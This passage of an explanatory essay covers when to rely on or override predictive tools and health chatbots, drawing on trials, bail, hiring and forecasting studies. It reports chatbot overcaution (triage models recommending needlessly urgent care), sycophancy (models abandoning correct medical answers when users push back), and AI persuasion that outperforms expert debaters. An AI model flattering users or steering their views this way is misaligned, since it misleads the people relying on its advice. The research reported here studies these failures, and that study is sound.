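| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group, who used their usual sources, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots did not even produce augmentation on these tasks, because people did no better with them than without them.

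Bean and colleagues traced part of the loss to what people typed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important facts, and in only seven of those did the person mention more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the possible answers. The effect is visible in how often each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition:

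| Chatbot | Given the full scenario | Talking with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The rest of the loss came after the chatbot replied. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but people's final answers included one only about half as often. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

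The chatbots made mistakes too. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% makes the human contribution look worse than it was. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so a long list was more likely to succeed than a short one. Copying every condition the chatbot mentioned would have doubled people's scores, but a patient gains little from a list that is two-thirds wrong. The choice of action is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options, and the gap there was about 12 percentage points.

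A patient also could not have got the chatbots' solo results by taking no part in the process. The chatbots did well alone because doctors had written the scenario and included all the necessary facts. At home, somebody has to notice the symptoms and decide which to mention. The grower in the frost example can rely on the tool directly because it gets its data without the grower's help. A medical chatbot depends on the person for its data, and that person must also judge its advice.

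### Have newer models changed the result?

The three models in the UK trial are more than two years old, and nobody seems to have published a full repeat with current ones. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* registers a similar trial comparing laypeople using a chatbot with others using ordinary internet search. That trial is complete, but its results do not appear to be public. One of the UK trial's researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain. Most such studies test the models without real users, so they can show whether the advice has improved but not whether people now use it better.

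*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real cases in which people had asked online whether to see a doctor. Newer models were not more accurate overall. The best, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, tested in the final round in January 2026, was right 52% of the time, and in all but one of its 217 errors it recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Kopka said in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* that advice which is almost always the same offers no real guidance.

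*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found the opposite fault. The consumer health service, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Kopka and colleagues' cases included only two emergencies, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that many of the failures occurred because the test forced the model to choose from four lettered options and prevented it from asking questions. If they are right, the 52% figure is a poor guide to what patients see, but it is further evidence that the format of a question can change the advice.

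*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, and many of the answers were accurate and safe. All three models still underestimated the urgency of some cases and made major safety errors, especially in acute illness.

Getting the facts out of the patient remains a weak point for chatbots. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared resident physicians with language models on 60 difficult cases. Each could ask the same simulated patient questions for up to 20 turns. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in about 27%. One model stopped after five turns and was right only 25% of the time. Simulated patients are an imperfect substitute for people, though. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient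 in their own scenarios, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

A system designed to take a medical history may do better. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which AMIE questioned 98 real patients before their appointments and wrote a summary for the doctor. Clinicians monitored the conversations and never had to stop one for safety, although they found one invented statement and clarified medical points in five cases. The result is encouraging, but with only 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3%. These patients also went on to see a doctor, whereas the people in the UK trial had to decide for themselves what to do.

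### When a chatbot agrees with you

Many people go to a chatbot with an opinion already formed and feel surer when it agrees. How much surer they should be depends on a likelihood ratio:

P(it agrees | you are right) / P(it agrees | you are wrong)

Suppose the grower finds brown blossom and is 60% sure that the cause is frost rather than disease. The grower types "I think this is frost damage" and the chatbot agrees. Here is what the answer is worth from a candid source and from one that tends to agree with everybody:

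| | Candid source | Agreeable source |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the grower is right | 90% | 95% |
| Agrees when the grower is wrong | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio for agreement | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Grower's probability after agreement | 87% | 64% |
| Grower's probability after disagreement | 16% | 27% |

If the agreeable source agrees, the grower's probability should rise only from 60% to 64%. Disagreement from that source is rarer and much more informative, and should lower the probability from 60% to 27%.

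Chatbots sometimes go along with a user's mistaken view, which researchers call sycophancy. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured it in 1.2 million trials with 500 medical questions and five models that anyone can download. In half of the designs, the model first answered on its own. If the answer was correct, the user then contradicted it with a false but plausible claim. The models gave up the correct answer in 7% of these trials. The rate was 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B and 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

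A model can agree with a correct user at most 100% of the time, so if it agrees with a wrong user 7% of the time, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.07, or about 14. Agreement could therefore still be good evidence that the user is right. But these trials included only questions that the model had already answered correctly. A user with a hard question can't know whether it is one of those, and a model with no firm answer of its own may defer to the user more often.

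The odds that a model would give in were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as with a layperson. The DeepSeek model gave up its correct answer 21% of the time with users who claimed to be physicians, so its agreement is at most about 5 times as likely when such a user is right as when they are wrong (the likelihood ratio). A doctor who wants a second opinion may therefore learn less from a chatbot's agreement than a patient would.

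The subject of the question mattered even more than the choice of model. The odds of a model giving in were about 16 times higher than average on the questions where this happened most, compared with 5.6 times higher for the models that did it most. A low overall rate therefore gives only limited reassurance about any particular question.

When users put the false claim in their first message, citing invented sources made the models more likely to accept it, but when users raised the claim after the model had answered, invented sources made it less persuasive. In those later messages, the models gave in most often (8.7% of the time) to users who offered no evidence. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined evidence in later messages more closely, while a bare contradiction made them less confident in their own answers. So if a chatbot changes its answer after the grower types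 "I don't think that's right", the change is poor evidence that the original answer was wrong.

### When a chatbot argues well

A chatbot can also change a user's mind rather than agree with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 online conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders appeared to be more persuasive than the average AI.

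The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) likewise reports that earlier large experiments found that factual detail mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual, although studies disagree about how much tailoring adds.

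The effect extends beyond questionnaires to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

Like agreement from a sycophant, feeling persuaded by a source is weak evidence that its position is right if the source can move people a long way toward whatever position its operator selects. The debaters picked the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively, and the researchers told the AI to argue for the same ones. An argument can contain only true facts and still leave out the most important ones on the other side.

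A little preparation may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson offers some protection. But a lesson that made people resist every argument would also make them ignore good advice, so a useful defence has to help them tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Checks a user can make

Few people question a chatbot's answers within the chat. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* reports a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 people in the US. When the subject was politics, law or government, users objected to an answer in 1.6% of conversations and asked for evidence in 0.22%. Some of the others may have checked elsewhere, which the messages wouldn't show.

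Each of the following checks takes a minute or two, and each detects a different fault:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which further facts would change the advice | Information you left out | Facts that neither you nor the chatbot thinks of |
| Start a new conversation and present the opposite view as your own | Agreement that depends on what you believe | Errors the chatbot makes whatever you believe |
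| Ask the same question again in several new conversations | Unstable answers | Errors that recur every time |
| Ask for the strongest case against the advice | One-sided selection of facts | Facts missing from both cases |
| Ask for sources and open them | Invented or misread sources | Relevant sources the chatbot left out |
| Consult a source that doesn't rely on the chatbot | Errors peculiar to the chatbot | Errors that both sources share |

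If the chatbot agrees that the blossom has frost damage, and in a new conversation agrees just as readily that it has a disease, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the grower should ignore both answers. The grower can avoid this problem more simply by leaving their own opinion out of the question.

Asking a chatbot the same question again helps mainly when its answers differ. In Kopka and colleagues' tests, HealthCapital reports, GPT-5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 42% of cases, so many of its users could have found out that its advice was unreliable by asking twice. But a chatbot can also repeat the same wrong answer. GPT-5.2 was much more consistent and was still wrong on nearly half of its attempts. Taking the most common of ten answers didn't improve accuracy on average. Taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by four percentage points, because most errors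 were too cautious, but that rule would be dangerous for a patient who might be having an emergency.

Users need to take the same care with the sources a chatbot cites. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) asked chatbots to support their answers to medical questions with clinical studies, and compared the results with reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that searches for all the relevant trials on a question. On average, an answer cited 39% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers included. A user who opened every link might find that each study was real and accurately described, and still not know whether the missing 61% reached the opposite conclusion.

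Asking for a short answer may also help. Long explanations made readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study more confident without improving their judgement, and the persuasive effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' AI fell by about four points when its messages were short and slow. Neither team tested whether users who ask for brevity make better decisions. A short answer can also leave out a warning, so it's worth asking separately what could go wrong.

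Of these checks, only consulting an outside source brings in evidence from beyond the chatbot. In the UK trial, people with a search engine and the health service's website chose the right action as often as people with a chatbot. The grower could send a sample of the brown blossom to a plant laboratory and ring the buyer about the contract.

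## When does overriding the tool help?

Meehl's 1954 book on experts and formulas includes a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Based on general facts about a man, the formula gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no information about the leg, and people rarely go to the cinema hours after breaking one. He will probably stay at home, however good the formula's record is.

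The override is sound because the missing fact is almost decisive. Suppose broken legs are 500 times as common before evenings at home as before evenings at the cinema. The odds that he goes then fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 56, a probability below 2%. Now suppose you knew only that he seemed tired at lunch, which the formula also leaves out. Tiredness might be just twice as common before evenings at home, in which case the probability would fall from 90% to 82% and he would still probably go.

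People tend to treat weak evidence, such as tiredness, as if it were as decisive as a broken leg. Sometimes the tool has already used the evidence. A clear, still evening feels like a strong reason to expect frost, but the forecast takes it into account. People also see patterns in random variation. And a pointless override often turns out well by luck. If someone overrides a series of 70% forecasts for no good reason, they will still be right 30% of the time, which is often enough to keep their confidence up.

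### How costly must a failure be?

A person who checks every recommendation will catch some of the tool's failures and spoil some of its good recommendations. Let f be the share of cases in which the tool fails, c the share of those failures that the person catches, and w the share of the other cases in which the person wrongly overrides the tool. Catching a failure saves F, and a wrong override costs W. In an average case, the check gains fcF and loses (1 − f)wW, so it pays if

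F/W > (1 − f)w / (fc)

Suppose the tool fails in 1% of cases, and the person catches half of these failures but wrongly overrides 5% of the rest. In 10,000 cases, the person prevents 50 failures and makes 495 wrong overrides. A failure must therefore cost about ten times as much as a wrong override for the check to pay. The result changes a great deal with the numbers:

| Tool fails in | Person catches | Person wrongly overrides | A failure must cost at least |
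|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of cases | 50% of failures | 5% of the rest | 9.9 wrong overrides |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 99 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 99.9 |

When failures are rare, avoiding wrong overrides matters more than catching every failure. Catching all failures instead of half halves the break-even ratio, while cutting wrong overrides from 5% to 1% of the cases where the tool is right reduces it to a fifth. Someone who overrides 5% of failures and 5% of all other cases does no better than overriding at random.

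Running the heaters costs the grower $2,000 a night, and a frost without them costs $50,000. If the automatic system leaves the heaters off, lighting them in time for a frost saves $48,000, which is 24 times the $2,000 lost by lighting them needlessly. With the numbers in the top row, the check gains $240 and loses $99 a night on average, for a net gain of $141. It is worth doing if the grower values the lost sleep at less than that.

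Overriding in the other direction is much harder to justify, because the evidence needed for an override depends on which mistake it risks. With a threshold of 4%, the grower should be more than 96% sure that frost won't come before switching off heaters that the system has lit.

### Changes to sales forecasts

Companies provide some of the best field evidence, because many record both the software's sales forecast and the one their staff chose. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 such forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. The software mostly projected past sales forward. Staff from marketing, sales and production then met to discuss promotions, customers' plans and other news, and changed 19% of the forecasts overall. The manufacturers changed most of theirs, and one changed 92%.

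A coming promotion can be a real broken leg, since software that sees only past sales has no way of predicting it. The results depended on whether staff raised or lowered the forecast, and by how much. Here, an adjustment counts as large if it was above the median size for its direction and company:

| Adjustment | Typical error, software alone | Typical error after adjustment | Small changes in the right direction | Large changes in the right direction |
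|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 77% | 82% |

Lowering a forecast helped everywhere. Raising a forecast reduced the manufacturers' typical error slightly, but a minority of bad increases pushed their average error from 29% to 40%. At the retailer, raising a forecast doubled the typical error. Large changes went in the right direction more often than small ones, probably because staff made them when they had solid information, such as a confirmed promotion.

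Even an adjustment in the right direction can make a forecast worse if it is too large. If the software forecasts sales of 100 and the true figure is 120, raising the forecast to anything below 140 improves it, and raising it above 140 is worse than leaving it alone. About half of the retailer's increases went in the wrong direction, and another third overshot actual sales. Only 17% stopped short of actual sales, and an increase that does so always improves the forecast.

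Percentage errors exaggerate the harm somewhat. A forecast of 200 when sales are 100 has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 100 when sales are 200 has an error of only 50%, so the measure is harsher on forecasts that are too high. Lowered forecasts may also have looked better than they were, because a shop that orders too little can't sell more than it has. But neither effect easily explains why the retailer so often raised forecasts that should have been lowered. The final paper, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), attributes the pattern to a general bias towards optimism.

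The retailer's software was not especially accurate. Where staff raised its forecasts, simply repeating the previous week's sales gave a typical error of 20.9%, slightly lower than the software's and less than half that of the adjusted forecasts. Users can't necessarily improve a tool's forecasts, even when there is room for improvement.

More recent evidence is only slightly more favourable to human adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though results varied somewhat between datasets. When forecasters changed US weather guidance in 2012, their large changes to temperature forecasts helped more than their small ones.

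### Recruiters who hired against a test

Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so overrides are harder to judge in hiring than in sales. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

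Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant instead of a green one, or a red applicant instead of a yellow or green one. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among 445 recruiters, those with an exception rate one standard deviation above the average hired workers whose jobs were 6–7% shorter, even when compared with recruiters at the same location who had similar applicants. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have found workers who stayed longer.

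To learn about the applicants whom recruiters rejected, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people who were passed over one month and hired from the same pool later. Among these late hires, applicants rated green stayed about 4% longer than the yellows whom recruiters had chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds who had been hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. The late hires may have been better than the applicants who were never hired, so the comparison only partly shows how rejected applicants would have done.

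The data also didn't record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where a green applicant turned down an offer. The result held when the researchers kept only the pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this mistake was less likely.

The study gives good reason to doubt recruiters who override the test often. It doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, or that a firm would do best by allowing none. Hoffman and colleagues caution that a recruiter's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

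### Judges who overrode a risk score

Bail decisions have the same gap in the evidence, because a judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed another crime if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates these missing outcomes in 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

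The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate suggests that misconduct would be 16% if judges released everyone below that score, as the algorithm would with its cutoff there. Angelova and colleagues repeated this at many cutoffs so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. That way, a lenient judge didn't look worse merely for releasing more people.

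The judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin toss.

These figures depend heavily on how the researchers extended the line. If they had assumed nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several ways of drawing the line gave similar results, which makes the main finding fairly credible. The estimates for individual judges are much less certain, so a court couldn't use them to pick out the best judges and give only them discretion. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive because the sample is small.

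The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, in similar cases, and used the facts behind its score in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a vivid case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, even though that case gave them almost no information about the next defendant.

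### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A fault in a child-welfare tool created a test that researchers could not ethically have set up. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. For a time, the software wrongly read parts of families' records as zero, so some scores were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

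The workers paid attention to the tool, investigating 71% of the cases with the highest recalculated risk after it was introduced, up from 58% before. But they also noticed many of its errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

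They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. For the highest scores, the tool labelled investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of mistaken labels and somewhat less than 34% of correct ones, a modest difference.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could hear the caller, could look up the correct records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. They wonder whether people who start work with the tool already in place would do as well. The screen showed no reasons for the score. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the full records.

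The study is good evidence that people can protect against faulty inputs, but not that they can improve on a tool that works. It mostly compared the hotline workers' decisions with the tool's own corrected score. The judges and recruiters had to do better than a working tool on real outcomes, and the hotline workers might have failed to do that too.

### Why the results differ

| | What people knew that the tool didn't | Outcomes on record | Possible pressures | Was the tool's error visible? |
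|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales teams | Promotions, customers' plans | Sales of every product | Optimism, company politics | Rarely before the sales came in |
| Recruiters | Interviews, CVs | How long the people they hired stayed | Hiring targets, personal preferences | No |
| Judges | Details of the charge, officers' notes | Conduct of released defendants | Blame for a released defendant's crime | No |
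| Hotline workers | The call | Findings of investigations | Limited staff, supervisor's approval | Often, in the county's records |

All four groups had private information, so that alone is not enough to make overriding the tool helpful. The hotline workers had an advantage because they could check a fact. If a record shows earlier reports about a family, a worker can see that a count of zero is wrong without being good at prediction. A recruiter who disagrees with a test has only their own prediction to set against it.

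Prompt feedback doesn't guarantee good overrides either. Sales teams saw the outcome of every forecast within weeks. But after the manufacturers' staff had changed a forecast in the wrong direction, 33% of their changes in the next period were also in the wrong direction, and the figure was 43% for increases. Fildes and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which people kept making harmful adjustments while a display showed that they were losing money by doing so. Recruiters had less chance to learn, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired.

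Incentives can change how often people override a tool without improving their judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They soon reverted, and defendants' misconduct barely changed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that judges could share the blame with the algorithm if a release went wrong. A low override rate may therefore mean that people trust the tool, or only that following it protects them from blame.

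### Aims the tool was not scored on

A person may override a tool because they care about something it doesn't predict. The hotline score estimates future removals and reports, but a worker may know that colleagues investigated the same family last week. The worker could reasonably decide not to investigate again even if the score is accurate, and a study that counted this decision as an error would be unfair to the worker.

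Researchers can test this defence if someone names the other aim. Recruiters might have accepted less loyal workers to get faster ones, so Hoffman and colleagues checked output per hour for about a quarter of the people hired. They found no sign that exceptions raised output. The law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but some might care more about violent crime than about missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis for each kind of misconduct and got similar results.

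Judges may legitimately pursue several goals in sentencing, so a departure from a risk score isn't necessarily a mistake. But some hidden aims are unacceptable. *Man and machine* describes a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race was among the factors that predicted judges' departures from the algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black defendants.

A legitimate aim other than accuracy should change the decision, not the forecast. A company worried about running out of stock can hold extra. If its staff inflate the sales forecast instead, the ordering system will add its usual safety margin to a figure that already includes one. Similarly, a grower who fears ruin can light the heaters at a 2% chance of frost without believing the chance is higher.

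Keeping the two apart also makes overrides easier to judge later. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, recommends recording both the algorithm's output and how the advisers used it. A grower could do this with one line in the diary giving the forecast, the decision, and whether the reason for any override was the weather or the farm's finances.

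## Does a human in the loop protect against rare, large failures?

A check can lower the average result and still be worth having, because some losses are too large to recover from. Suppose a fruit grower's automatic frost system works well in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year it leaves the heaters off on a night of severe frost. The grower could pay someone to watch the orchard on cold nights. Wages and some needless heating would cost $20,000 a year, but the watcher would prevent most of the damage in the bad year:

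| | Ordinary year | Year when the tool fails | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | $100,000 | −$300,000 | $80,000 |
| Tool with a check | $80,000 | −$50,000 | $73,500 |

The check costs the grower $6,500 a year on average. A large company could drop it and absorb the occasional loss. A grower who would go bankrupt after losing $200,000 in one year should probably keep it, because the chance of at least one failure in twenty years is 64%. The check gives the grower robustness, meaning acceptable results even when the prediction is badly wrong or conditions have changed.

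Nobody knows exactly how often a rare failure happens, which is another reason to look at the worst case. The check would also raise average profit if the tool failed in more than 7.4% of years, but the grower could not tell that rate from 5% using twenty years of records, which would contain on average one failure at 5% and about one and a half at 7.4%. The worst loss is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on the value of the crop.

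### When the best-looking option is overrated

Some large losses begin when a user chooses between options. A tool that rates several options will overrate some and underrate others, so a user who always picks the top-rated option will tend to pick one it has overrated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a simple example in which three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 standard deviations too high. The figure rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. If a grower compares three new apple varieties, each really worth $50,000 a year, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of $10,000, the highest estimate will average $58,500.

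The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate, which averages zero.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options differ in value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the user picks the best one 73% of the time but still overrates the chosen option by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper had put the average overestimate at 0.22.

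The winner's curse can affect even a single proposal if the user acts only when the estimate is favourable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that test and adopt their own changes, gives an example in which the true effect of a change is a loss of one unit and the measurement has a standard error of one unit. The change looks like an improvement only 16% of the time, but when it does, the measurement overstates the effect by 1.53 units on average.

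### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar options have usually been worth. Let m be the average true value of such options, s the standard deviation of their true values, and σ the tool's typical error. If both the values and the errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

adjusted estimate = m + k(estimate − m), where k = s²/(s² + σ²)

Suppose new varieties in the district have been worth $50,000 a year on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000. The tool has little data on variety A and much more on variety B:

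| Variety | Tool's estimate | Typical error | k | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70,000 | $10,000 | 0.2 | $54,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $2,500 | 0.8 | $58,000 |

A grower whose present variety reliably earns $56,000 would switch to A if they relied on the raw estimates. Based on the adjusted estimates, B is better than A, and switching to A would probably lose money. Smith and Winkler proved that choosing by adjusted estimates removes the expected disappointment, provided the prior (the assumed range of true values) is right.

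Ben-Haim asks where that prior should come from. If there are many similar cases, a computer can estimate it from them, using the hierarchical methods that the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If there are few, a person may have to supply it. A grower who knows what the neighbours earned from their last few new varieties can use that to correct an estimate that is much too high. But the grower should settle on a prior before seeing the tool's figures and apply it to every option, because doubting only the estimates they dislike would add a new bias.

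Good accuracy and calibration don't remove the winner's curse. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that sends refugees to the cities where a model predicts they are most likely to find work. They built the data so that no method of choosing cities could beat random assignment. When they used the model's own predictions to judge the result, as most published studies do, employment seemed to rise by about 60%. Published estimates of the increase for real refugee programmes range from 22% to 75%.

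A model can be accurate for the kinds of placement in its data and less accurate for the unusual ones that an optimiser picks out. A second model trained on separate data can make the same mistakes there. Real outcomes are a safer check, for example those of refugees whom chance had already sent to the city the algorithm would have chosen. The simulation shows that a person who checks only the model's accuracy could approve a worthless plan. It doesn't show that the real programmes fail, because one of the teams behind the published estimates has since used real outcomes in this way and still found gains.

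Sometimes other people do the selecting. The US property company Zillow used pricing algorithms to make offers on homes it planned to resell. Owners were presumably more likely to accept offers that were too high. According to BloombergQuint, the company raised its offers in spring 2021 after its models underestimated rising prices, and then bought almost 10,000 homes in the third quarter, more than twice as many as in the second.

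Zillow closed the business that November. Fortune (2021) reported that it had 9,800 homes left to sell and another 8,200 under contract, and expected to lose 5–7% on them. In a statement quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the company blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Sellers could choose which offers to accept, which probably made the losses worse, but the decision to bid higher may have mattered as much.

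### Rules that limit the loss

Computer scientists have designed rules that use a prediction but limit the damage if it is wrong. Their standard example is a skier who must rent or buy skis without knowing how many days they will ski. A grower faces the same problem with a wind machine, which protects blossom by mixing warmer air down into the orchard. Suppose hiring one costs $1,000 a night and buying one costs $10,000. A grower who knew how many nights they would need it should hire for fewer than ten nights and otherwise buy at the start.

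A grower with no forecast can hire for nine nights and buy on the tenth. At worst this costs $19,000 when the best choice would have cost $10,000, and no rule can guarantee a better ratio without using randomness. A grower who simply follows a forecast has no guaranteed limit on the cost relative to the best choice. If the forecast is for fewer than ten nights and the grower needs 60, hiring costs $60,000.

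Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a paper first published in 2018, give a rule between these two. The user picks a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust. Let b be the purchase price measured in nights of hire, which is 10 here. If the forecast is for b nights or more, the grower buys at the start of night λb. If it is for fewer, the grower waits until night b/λ. The total cost is then at most

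(1 + λ) × the best cost in hindsight, if the forecast is right

(1 + 1/λ) × the best cost in hindsight, however wrong the forecast is

With λ at 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3, and the grower buys on night 5 or night 20:

| Forecast | Nights needed | Best in hindsight | Follow the forecast | Ignore the forecast | Rule with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 30 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 | $14,000 |
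| 10 or more | 5 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $14,000 |
| Fewer than 10 | 5 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fewer than 10 | 60 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $19,000 | $29,000 |

In the last row, the rule costs less than half as much as following the forecast. In the second row, it costs more than either alternative, because the grower hires for four nights and then buys a machine for a single night's use. The guarantee limits the rule's cost relative to the best choice in hindsight, so a simpler rule can sometimes cost less.

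Reducing λ to 0.25 lowers the limit for a correct forecast to 1.25 times the best cost, but raises the limit for a wrong forecast to five times the best cost. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) points out that no rule of this kind can improve one limit without worsening the other.

Their own rule replaces the overall trust parameter with a probability for each case. Let v be a calibrated probability that the grower will need the machine for more than b nights. If v is 80% or less, the grower hires for b nights before buying. Above 80%, the grower hires for only

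b × √((1 − v)/v)

nights. That is 3.3 nights at a probability of 90% and one night at 99%. Averaged over all cases with the same forecast, the ratio of the actual cost to the best cost is never more than 1.8.

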